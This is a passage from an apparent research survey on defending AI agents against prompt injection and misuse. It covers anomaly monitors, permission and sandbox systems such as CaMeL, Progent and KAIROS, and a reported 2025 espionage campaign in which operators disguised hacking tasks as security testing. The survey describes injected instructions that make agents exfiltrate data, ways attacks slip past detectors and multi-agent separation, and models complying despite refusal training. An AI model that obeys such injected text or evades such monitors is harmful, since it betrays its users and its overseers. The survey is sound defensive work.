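Defenders reply that nobody should rely on one detector. Munirathinam argues that detectors based on unrelated signals force an attacker to evade all of them at once. In a small test, 20 attacks adapted to the style detector all got past it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20, and still caught 14 without its trained classifier. However, those attacks targeted only one detector, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

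A calculation shows what each side has in mind. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of attacks, and their misses are independent. The chance that an attack passes all three is

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

An attacker who sends one standard attack will almost certainly fail, but one who can keep sending new versions will need about $1/0.027 \approx 37$ attempts on average to succeed, and fewer if the attempts reveal a weakness that the detectors share. False alarms also accumulate. If each detector wrongly flags 4% of harmless texts, again independently, together they flag $1 - 0.96^3$, or about 11.5%.

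Layers therefore make an attack harder, and Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited". But the critics' point matters more for an agent that can run code on a machine with valuable files, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The agent's own model is another layer of defense, and it has improved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. The model failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they usually reach a working agent.

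### When spotting an attack is like spotting a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. In one example, an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company's restructuring asks the assistant to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen an agent's input usually miss such attacks, because detecting them becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie".

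The company had already written in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, and Gakh and Bahsi call the boundary between them "blurry". A better design might prevent some attacks that would never fool a person.

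Still, the comparison with lying points to a limit that no classifier can overcome by reading more carefully. A lie can be word for word the same as a true statement. Suppose identical emails reach many assistants, and a share $q$ of them are malicious. A detector that receives only the text has to treat every copy alike, so it will be wrong about at least this share of them:

$$\min(q,\, 1-q)$$

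To do better, a classifier needs facts from outside the text, such as who sent the email and whether the restructuring is real. AgentWatcher gets some of this context from the user's task, but the task would not show whether Alice wanted a light bulb.

A disguised instruction that describes, step by step, how to delete the list of user accounts is easier to judge than IssueTrojanBench's requests to install a malicious package, because a model that understands the steps has most of the information it needs to refuse. OpenAI advises assuming that some manipulation will succeed and designing agents to limit the damage.

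## Monitoring agent behaviour for anomalies

A text classifier can't distinguish a malicious email from an identical honest one, but a behaviour monitor also records what the agent does after reading the email. The difficulty is that the monitor needs a profile of the agent's normal work against which an attack would stand out.

Researchers have built such profiles from several kinds of records. Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface to files, databases and web services, and a gateway can log the order and content of these calls without access to the model. A monitor can also record the system calls that the agent's programs make, or track data between steps, such as text from a private file that appears in an outgoing email. It can also measure how far a request is from the agent's stated purpose.

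Some work described as anomaly detection uses no learned profile. *SentinelAgent* (2025) is closer to specification-based detection. It represents the interactions between agents and tools as a graph, a language model judges the behaviour in the graph against security policies, and people review the results.

### Agents with one job

*TraceAegis* monitors agents that follow a fixed workflow. From past normal runs, the detector learns which tools come before others and which can run in either order. One of its two test agents refers patients to clinic departments, and it may send a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress to either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. A language model then summarises the conditions for each step, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new run if the sequence of tools is unfamiliar, or if the sequence is familiar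 but breaks a condition, such as when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

The other agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers collected 1,300 normal runs and created 300 abnormal ones. They report precision (the share of alarms that were real), recall (the share of anomalies caught) and accuracy, but not the false alarm rate. Their figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, so that rate can be calculated.

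| Language model used by TraceAegis | Clinic: anomalies caught | Clinic: normal runs flagged | Purchasing: anomalies caught | Purchasing: normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% | 16% | 86% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

Even for agents this predictable, the false alarm rate ranged from 1% to 36%, depending on the agent and on which model wrote and applied the conditions.

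The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. It caught 132 of 140 anomalies that the company's testers had created. In one case, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before running its checks, and TraceAegis detected the attack from the changed order. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew the profile. Such an attacker could attempt a mimicry attack by calling tools in the usual order with values that the conditions allow.

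Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, did test an attacker who knew the detector. Their main test agent may answer only questions about recipes. PVDetector uses the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers while processing a request. The researchers gave the model 30 pairs of requests, each with one permitted request (how to make a cake) and one forbidden request (why people should recycle). For each layer $l$ they averaged the difference between the hidden states:

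$$v_l = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\left(h^{\text{forbidden}}_{i,l} - h^{\text{permitted}}_{i,l}\right)$$

The result is a direction that leads from permitted requests towards forbidden ones. A new request with hidden state $h_l$ then gets a score for how far it lies in that direction:

$$s_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

PVDetector combines the scores from the most informative layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. It needs no examples of attacks. With Llama 3.1 as the agent's model, it flagged 0.85% of normal requests and caught every attack across five methods of getting the agent to ignore its restrictions. An adaptive attacker with full access to the model searched for text that would lower the score and still make the agent comply, but PVDetector caught all of these attacks too. As the attacker put more weight on lowering the score, the agent complied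 less often, eventually less than 5% of the time.

The test was easier than it may seem from these numbers, because the researchers left out forbidden requests that the agent accepted when asked plainly and permitted requests that it refused. The forbidden requests also came from general collections of instructions and exam questions, so most of them probably had little to do with cooking. A simulated factory monitor, which may read data but not change it, required a finer distinction. PVDetector again missed no attacks, but it flagged 3.67% of normal requests. A direction learned from one agent also worked less well on another. When the researchers used the trip planner's direction on the recipe agent, PVDetector missed 27% of the attacks made with one of the five methods.

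PVDetector's success also shows that trained refusal can fail even when the model's hidden states contain the information that a request is forbidden. When an attack got the model to answer, its hidden states still resembled those for a forbidden request.

### Agents that can do almost anything

A general coding agent reads files, installs packages, starts programs and opens network connections during ordinary work, and an attack is likely to consist of the same actions. Forrest and colleagues expected their 1996 detector to work because most programs run unchanging code. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this condition does not hold.

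The researchers ran an agent modelled on OpenClaw on four kinds of work, including coding, and used 176 normal runs to train the detectors. They tested the detectors on 60 other normal runs and 55 attacks on the agent's "self-state", the files that hold its memory, instructions and settings. One of the detectors was STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of six system calls, as the 1996 detector did.

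| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIDE | Sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| AIDE | Files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System events, using written rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Graphs of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Separate profile for each kind of work | Size and timing of writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |

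(Where a total is smaller than 55 or 60, the detector could not judge the other runs.)

STIDE caught every attack because it flagged almost everything, including 26 of the 28 normal runs in which the agent never changed its self-state. The profile of writes did better but covered fewer than half of the attacks. Using a separate profile for each kind of work reduced its false alarms only from 10 to 7.

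Chen and colleagues trace the problem to malicious and normal actions that look identical to the operating system. An agent may save a note about the user's preferences, or a false note that an attacker has dictated. Either way, the same process writes to the same memory file, so a detector that receives only these facts cannot tell the two apart. More thorough logging of the same facts would not help. In 21 attacks and 21 matching normal runs, the logs always showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it, but they contained no basis for calling one change malicious.

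In a larger study, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more useful evidence in system calls. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, each with about 3,500 system events. The typical malicious session matched the typical normal one on every feature that later proved useful, and the two groups differed only in their more extreme sessions. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal session, so guessing scores 0.5. Falco's default rules, written for servers, scored about 0.57.

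Trained detectors did much better, even on attack families absent from their training data. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.75 using system calls alone and 0.85 with features of the agent's transcript and tools added. A small language model trained on summaries of the system calls scored 0.92.

System calls helped most when the transcript did not show the attack. When a tool secretly copied passwords or keys into a log, detectors that used only the transcript and tool descriptions averaged 0.59, while those that used system calls averaged 0.98. The transcript was more useful for detecting an attack that planted misleading references in retrieved text, where detectors scored 0.91 with the transcript and 0.70 with system calls.

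These detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so their success supports anomaly detection only indirectly. They also learned some patterns specific to Claude Code. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.66 because it had relied on the number of files in the temporary folder. Claude Code always creates files there, but the other agent created none in 57% of its sessions.

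Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested which part of a tool call reveals an attack. The main data set had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output, or both. A detector limited mainly to tool names and response lengths scored 0.64. The same kind of detector scored 0.92 using the content of the calls instead, and XGBoost reached 0.975. Most attacks evidently left the agent's choice of tools unchanged, so a profile of tool sequences alone would have missed much of the difference between normal and attacked sessions.

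Small content changes were also hard to detect. In one test, a content-based detector caught 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, for example by replacing one file path with another. The malicious packages in IssueTrojanBench relied on a similarly small change.

Zavrak also found a flaw in the usual way of testing such detectors. If normal and malicious sessions are split at random between training and testing, the same tasks appear in both, and a detector can do well by recognising the task. The score of the detector that did not use content fell from 0.90 to 0.64 on tasks that were not in its training data. The content-based results may have a similar flaw. All the attacks involved one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector could have partly learned that model's style.

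Zavrak's XGBoost detector caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, only about 1.3% of alarms would be real. An operator with 10,000 sessions a day would have to search through about 700 false alarms to find nine attacks.

The main experiments in these three studies did not include attackers who adapted to the detectors. Chen and colleagues describe attacks that hide in busy periods or spread a change over many small writes, but they tested only single changes made all at once.

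### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers have tried to make an agent's harmful work look routine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few.

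The group's own software divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. One might scan a network, another check whether a stolen password worked, and another sort data taken from a database. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

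The operators disguised the purpose of these tasks by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping to test defences. The claim was plausible because security testers also scan networks and try passwords, with the owner's permission. The operators relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools, so there was little unusual software for a signature to match. They also kept the overall plan in their own software. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

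Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually exposed the campaign. It also mentions thousands of requests at the peak, with several operations per second, but cites this as evidence that the AI was working autonomously, not as the trigger for detection. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

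This incident is the best real-world evidence that behaviour can reveal what a single request conceals. It is weaker evidence for anomaly detection in the strict sense, because Anthropic does not say what kind of detector raised the alarm. A classifier trained on known attacks could also have raised it by combining evidence from many requests. The alarm also came too late to prevent some of the intrusions.

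Anthropic did not report how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed, how many tasks Claude refused, or how often the same check flags honest security testers. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing no prompts, logs or technical traces of the intrusions, and for not explaining why it blamed a Chinese group, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records corporate controversies.

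Anthropic's next misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russia-linked espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Martin (2026) points out that this report does include technical indicators that other defenders can use, but gives no broader figures for the scale of misuse. A company can count only the campaigns it has caught, so nobody outside can work out what share it misses.

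The 2025 campaign resembled a mimicry attack in that each visible step could pass as normal work. But Wagner and Soto used their knowledge of a detector's profile to fit an entire sequence of system calls inside it, whereas the espionage group disguised only the individual tasks, leaving the scale and persistence of the whole operation visible. To imitate a real testing firm more closely, the group would have had to work more slowly or attack fewer targets, losing part of the advantage of using AI.

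A system-call detector has no information about a program's purpose, so an attacker has to match the patterns it accepts. The espionage group instead gave Claude a false reason for the work. Claude may have recognised a network scan and accepted it because scans are legitimate when the network's owner has agreed to them. A complete profile of honest security testing would include most of the tasks in this campaign. To tell the campaign from honest testing, a defender would need to know whether the owner had given permission, which does not appear in a record of the agent's actions.

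### Harmful goals split into harmless steps

A monitor can combine evidence from steps that mean little individually. Suppose that step $i$ is $r_i$ times as common in attacks as in normal work, and that the steps are independent. Then

$$\text{odds of an attack after } n \text{ steps} = \text{odds before} \times r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$$

If each of ten independent steps is twice as common in attacks as in normal work, together they multiply the odds of an attack by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. This would raise the odds from about one in 1,000 to about even, although no single step would justify an alarm. But if the normal work is itself security testing, each step may be about as common in it as in attacks, and the odds would barely change. One ordinary task can also produce a series of related steps, and treating these as independent overstates the evidence.

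*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) simulates attacks split across several questions to an office assistant with access to a company's documents. The assistant should refuse a direct request for a confidential document, so the attacker asks a series of innocent-looking questions and uses each answer to choose the next. If the secret contains $H$ bits of information and each answer reveals at least $b$ bits, the attacker needs about $H/b$ questions. A 128-bit key would take about 128 yes-or-no questions. In one simulation, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns.

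Because the attacker must ask many questions, a defender also has more to examine. Balashov and colleagues built an anomaly detector that considers the whole sequence, including how unusual the questions are, which parts of its input the model attends to, and how much sensitive material appears in its answers. It detected 96% of the divided attacks while flagging 5% of normal conversations. A simpler detector, which flagged only text that a language model found improbable, caught 70% at the same false alarm rate, probably because the attacker words each question to sound ordinary. However, these tests simulated data theft by conversation, and a coding agent produces a much more varied record.

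Neither result would apply directly to an operation like the espionage campaign, which ran across many sessions over several days. King and colleagues limit their study to one agent in one session, and Zavrak's detector also judges each session separately, after it has ended. A session that contains only a network scan could pass both, even if another session used the results to break in an hour later.

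To catch such a campaign, a monitor has to link sessions through something they share, such as an account, a target or a stolen password. The company that runs the model is well placed to do this because it can compare sessions aimed at different victims, while each victim has records only of the attack on itself. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing ways to investigate distributed operations. But the company can observe only the use of Claude, so an attacker who divides the work among several companies' models, or runs an open-weight model privately, leaves each company with fewer steps to link.

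## Limiting what an agent may do

A record of an agent's actions does not show whether a network's owner agreed to a scan, but someone who knows can write a rule beforehand that allows or forbids the scan. Specification-based detection relies on such rules.

### Rules for a program with a fixed job

Ko proposed this method in the 1990s because the weaknesses of privileged Unix programs were often hard to find, while it is easier to say what such a program is for. For example, a program that changes passwords has to write to the password file but does not need to send data over the network. Ko's prototype detected several known attacks immediately, and Ko called the specifications "precise and concise". Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt applied the approach to distributed systems in 1997.

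Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor judges a single run and cannot predict what comes next. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, after which no later step can repair the damage. If $\Gamma$ is the set of permitted runs, then for every run $\sigma$ outside $\Gamma$ there must be a step $i$ such that

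$$\sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma \quad \text{for every continuation } \tau$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run. Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file of notes and save the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to send the customer list to an outside server, and the agent obeys it.

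| Agent's step | Monitor's state before the step | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | No file read | Allow, and change the state to "file read" |
| Read the customer list | File read | Allow |
| Send the list to the outside server | File read | Stop the agent |

The monitor would have stopped the transfer whether the attacker had written the instruction as code, as one English sentence or as a list of routine steps, because it receives only the agent's action, not the wording of the instruction.

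However, the rule also blocks many harmless messages. For example, once the agent has read any file, it cannot tell a colleague that the user is running late. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce the exact requirement that no information from the file leaks, because whether a run leaks information depends on what the agent would have done in other runs. Sending the word "yes" reveals a secret only if the agent would have sent something else had the secret been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

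The monitor must also recognise every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may be deep inside the system. The developers who listed safe commands for Claude Code had much the same problem.

### A plan that untrusted data cannot change

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It lets an agent read untrusted data and still send messages by dividing the work between two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the poisoned notes and email the summary to Julie.

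1. The first model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program that reads the file, has the second model summarise it and emails the result to Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the first model cannot inspect.
3. The second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so if it obeys the hidden instruction, it can only produce a strange summary.
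4. The interpreter keeps track of which data each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

The program sends one email to one recipient, and nothing in the notes can add another. The labels matter when untrusted data has to affect a tool call. If the user wanted the summary to go to whoever is listed as chair in the notes, an attacker could insert a different address. The program would still follow its plan, and only a policy about recipients could stop the email.

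The separation can fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. One agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent copied the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

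The researchers fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data. They then tested five models on 949 attacks each. With ordinary CaMeL, at most 0.5% of the attacks on any model succeeded, and with separate channels none did.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent's usual loop in place and checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, such as a particular recipient, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

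Based on the user's request, a language model first writes rules that allow only a search for Alice's email. Alice's email contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email.

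An attacker could try to trick the model into adding the missing rule. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that answers logical questions, to compare each new set of rules $P'$ with the old set $P$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, Progent accepts the new rules automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any update that would allow a new call needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, this applied to 6% of updates.

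With Progent, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without a defence. On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the low rates came from the quality of the rules that the language model wrote and not from the solver's guarantee. Rules based only on the user's request, with no updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every new permission, no attack succeeded.

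### Limits on the code an agent runs

Rules about tool calls are less useful for a code interpreter agent, because its main tool runs whatever program the agent writes. A rule that allows some programs and forbids others would have to be based on the programs' text, as a syntax filter is.

A sandbox instead limits which folders and network addresses the running program can reach, whatever functions or spellings it uses. If the sandbox has no network access, the poisoned notes cannot make the agent send the customer list to a server.

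Developers already use such limits in products. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports that Claude Code combines a sandbox with rules about commands, and that Google's Chrome browser restricts which websites an agent can read or change. OpenAI4S, by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same permission checks to the agent's tool calls and to requests made by its running Python code.

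However, a sandbox restricts where data can go, regardless of what the data is. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Zhou and colleagues add that sandboxes make it hard to enforce rules that depend on the application, such as never sending one customer's data to another.

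One way to control code more precisely is to accept only part of the programming language. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checks each program against a permitted subset of Python. In the researchers' test, it blocked all 470 unsafe programs and allowed 98.1% of 164 safe ones. But they designed the settings for this test and permitted very little, and the safe programs were simple coding exercises. An agent that opens files or uses the network would need a larger subset, and the test does not measure how many attacks the larger subset would let through.

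Zhou and colleagues have the agent write Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what effects it can have. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it could have an effect the developer has not allowed. For example, the function that reads files may require a token for a permitted folder. The agent's program can't create a token for another folder, and the type checker rejects the program if it gives the function the location of the user-account list as text instead of a token.

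The same system can label data. When part of a program reads an untrusted web page, its trust level falls, and it can no longer write to destinations that require a higher level. A model that has read untrusted data can still use tools within these limits, unlike CaMeL's second model, which has no access to tools.

To test the worst case, the researchers changed the agent so that whenever it read an attacker's instruction, it received that instruction as its task. They ran 735 of these tests with each model.

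| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, even though the model had no chance to recognise any of them. The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by between 33% and 44%.

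### Holding an action until more is known

The first step of an attack can look legitimate. An agent may read a guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of a project. Many projects use hooks, so refusing to install any would block legitimate work. But a malicious hook could later steal a password or key.

KAIROS (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) can postpone the decision. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and a monitor outside the machine checks its file operations and network requests. Both the agent's tool calls and the scripts it writes have to go through these channels, which reduces Schneider's problem of finding every way to send a message.

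The monitor refuses any action that a fixed rule forbids. It allows an action if the values that direct it, such as the destination, come from a trusted source and the data it sends is allowed to go there. It holds most other actions for a second language model to judge, while the agent continues working on a temporary copy of its files. A person could also judge them. If the agent needs the answer to a request before it can continue, the second model has to decide immediately. In the example, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor refuses the request, and the second model then rejects the hook.

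An attacker may be able to get the second model to allow a harmful action, but the model can't override a fixed rule. The monitor detects sensitive data by comparing text, so it can also miss data that the agent deliberately encodes.

### Security and completed tasks

Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
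|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

KAIROS appears to offer the best balance, but its designers ran the comparison. They also connected the monitor to simulated calls instead of a virtual machine, because AgentDojo simulates its tools. The comparison therefore tests the monitor's decisions but not whether it would catch everything a script does. Attacks against Progent succeeded much more often than in its own designers' tests, which used a different model.

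Other researchers found a similar drop in task completion with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. One difficulty is that the first model has to write code to process data it can't inspect, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format. The drop seems to be smaller for more capable models. On a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

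A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by preventing useful work. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that removes every tool a language model considers unnecessary for the task. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. Under Schneider's theory, even a monitor that forbids everything enforces safety properties, because the program can never break one.

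Tasks that change as the agent works are especially difficult. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks, Hempel and colleagues report that agents under attack completed 55.5% of tasks with no defence, 37.1% with KAIROS and 5.8% with Progent. They left out CaMeL because it writes its program before the task begins. Much programming work is similarly open-ended, since an agent fixing a bug may not know which files to change until it finds the cause.

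AgentDojo's standard attacks are also now too weak to reveal much about defences for the newest models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL. Adaptive attacks are a harder test. When another language model rewrote each attack over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded against KAIROS and 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that succeeded against KAIROS mostly exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so KAIROS's second model treated the document's instructions as authorised.

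### Harm that the rules permit

CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted, and Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is harmless. But in CIBER's direct tests, the user made the harmful request. If a user asks CaMeL to delete the list of user accounts, the first model may refuse, but if it writes the program, the deletion becomes part of the trusted plan. These designs would therefore not remove a gap between requests in code and in words, because it would arise when the model first responds to the user.

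They would also offer little protection against CIBER's fake conversations and backdoors if the defender treated conversation history and standing instructions as trusted.

Rules set by someone other than the user can help in these cases. Progent lets an organisation add permanent rules that take priority over those written for a task. A sandbox that excludes the real list of user accounts also protects that list from everyone who gives the agent instructions.

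Even a good rule can permit harm if the attack needs the same permissions as the task, since an agent that can edit a project can also ruin it. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a different system for restricting agents. In 14 of the cases in its breakdown (78%), the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

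The malicious packages in IssueTrojanBench create this problem too. If the agent needs to install packages, a rule that permits installation also permits the attack. The organisation could allow only approved packages, but someone would have to check each one and keep the list up to date. KAIROS could hold the installation and observe what the package does, but this would help only if the package did something harmful before the task ended.

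### Who writes the rules?

People have long complained that specifications take expert time to write. Ko needed one for each privileged program but could reuse it every time the program ran. An agent, however, may do a different job for every request. Shi and colleagues point out that rules broad enough for every task cannot stop attacks, while rules designed for one task are too narrow for the next.

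Progent uses a language model to write new rules for each task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing rules by hand is error-prone, but that malicious text in a tool's output could cause an automatic update to loosen the rules. Progent's solver can detect the loosening, but someone still has to decide whether the task requires it. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to identify these without knowing which tools to trust.

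Frequent requests for approval make careful decisions less likely. Suppose an organisation's agents make 500 rule updates a day and 6% need approval. That is 30 requests a day, or about 900 a month. If one of these is malicious, the reviewer must find it among hundreds of legitimate requests, much like Axelsson's operator searching through false alarms. The requests may also be hard to understand. Zhou and colleagues note that Claude Code sometimes asks users to approve long, opaque commands, while users usually care about which files the agent can change.

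Some newer designs need fewer rules at the start. *APPA* (2026) lets developers leave some tools unlabelled. Data from these tools can pass through intermediate steps with an incomplete label, which the system completes when it needs to check the data. The developer still has to set limits on which labels the system can assign.

KAIROS needs only a short file listing trusted sources, sensitive data and permitted destinations, because the second model judges actions that these rules do not settle. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse all such actions instead, the attack success rate did not change measurably, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. About half of the harmless tasks the agent had completed therefore depended on a language model's judgement of actions that the written rules had not authorised.

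## Where the comparison with intrusion detection breaks

A language model made many of KAIROS's decisions, and classical intrusion detection had no such component. Language models change the problem in five ways that could make the comparison with misuse and anomaly detection misleading. Earlier security researchers encountered a version of each.

### Harmful code that does not exist yet

When a user describes a harmful operation in words, the program that will carry it out does not exist until the agent writes it, so a signature for that program has nothing to match in the request.

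Self-decoding viruses posed a similar problem, so antivirus software let them decode themselves in isolation and scanned the result. Defending an agent is easier in one respect, because the agent must pass its finished program to an interpreter in readable form, and the defender therefore always knows where to put a filter.

However, a virus's decoder is a function $d$ that always turns the same file $x$ into the same instructions $d(x)$, so a defender who runs it once has the final program. A language model instead draws a program $c$ from a probability distribution

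$$P(c \mid x, h)$$

where $x$ is the request and $h$ is the conversation so far. Running the model once reveals only one of the programs it might write. Suppose a filter would block 80% of them, and the agent tries again after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The attacker also gives up some control. A virus already contains the harmful instructions its author wrote, but an agent may refuse to write such instructions or may write something safer, as GPT-5-mini perhaps did in CIBER.

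This difference weakens the comparison for checks on incoming text, because they can't examine a program that doesn't exist yet. The comparison still holds for checks on the generated code and the running process.

### One model as detector and target

An attacker usually evades a signature by sending input that the detector and the target machine interpret differently. With trained refusal, the model that carries out the request is also the detector, so there is no such difference to exploit. The attacker instead needs the model to understand the request and still comply, which a false reason for the request can achieve.

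Attackers have sometimes compromised an intrusion detector along with the computer it protected. Anderson's clandestine user, for example, could take control of a computer and avoid being recorded. But that user had to break in first, whereas an attacker's text can affect an agent's trained refusal as soon as the model reads it.

Research on permissions offers a closer precedent. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records.

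Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user and could not indicate which it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and the company might add more. Tymshare's first remedy let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

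Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same problem for agents. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of a user or agent and a resource, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for a user and

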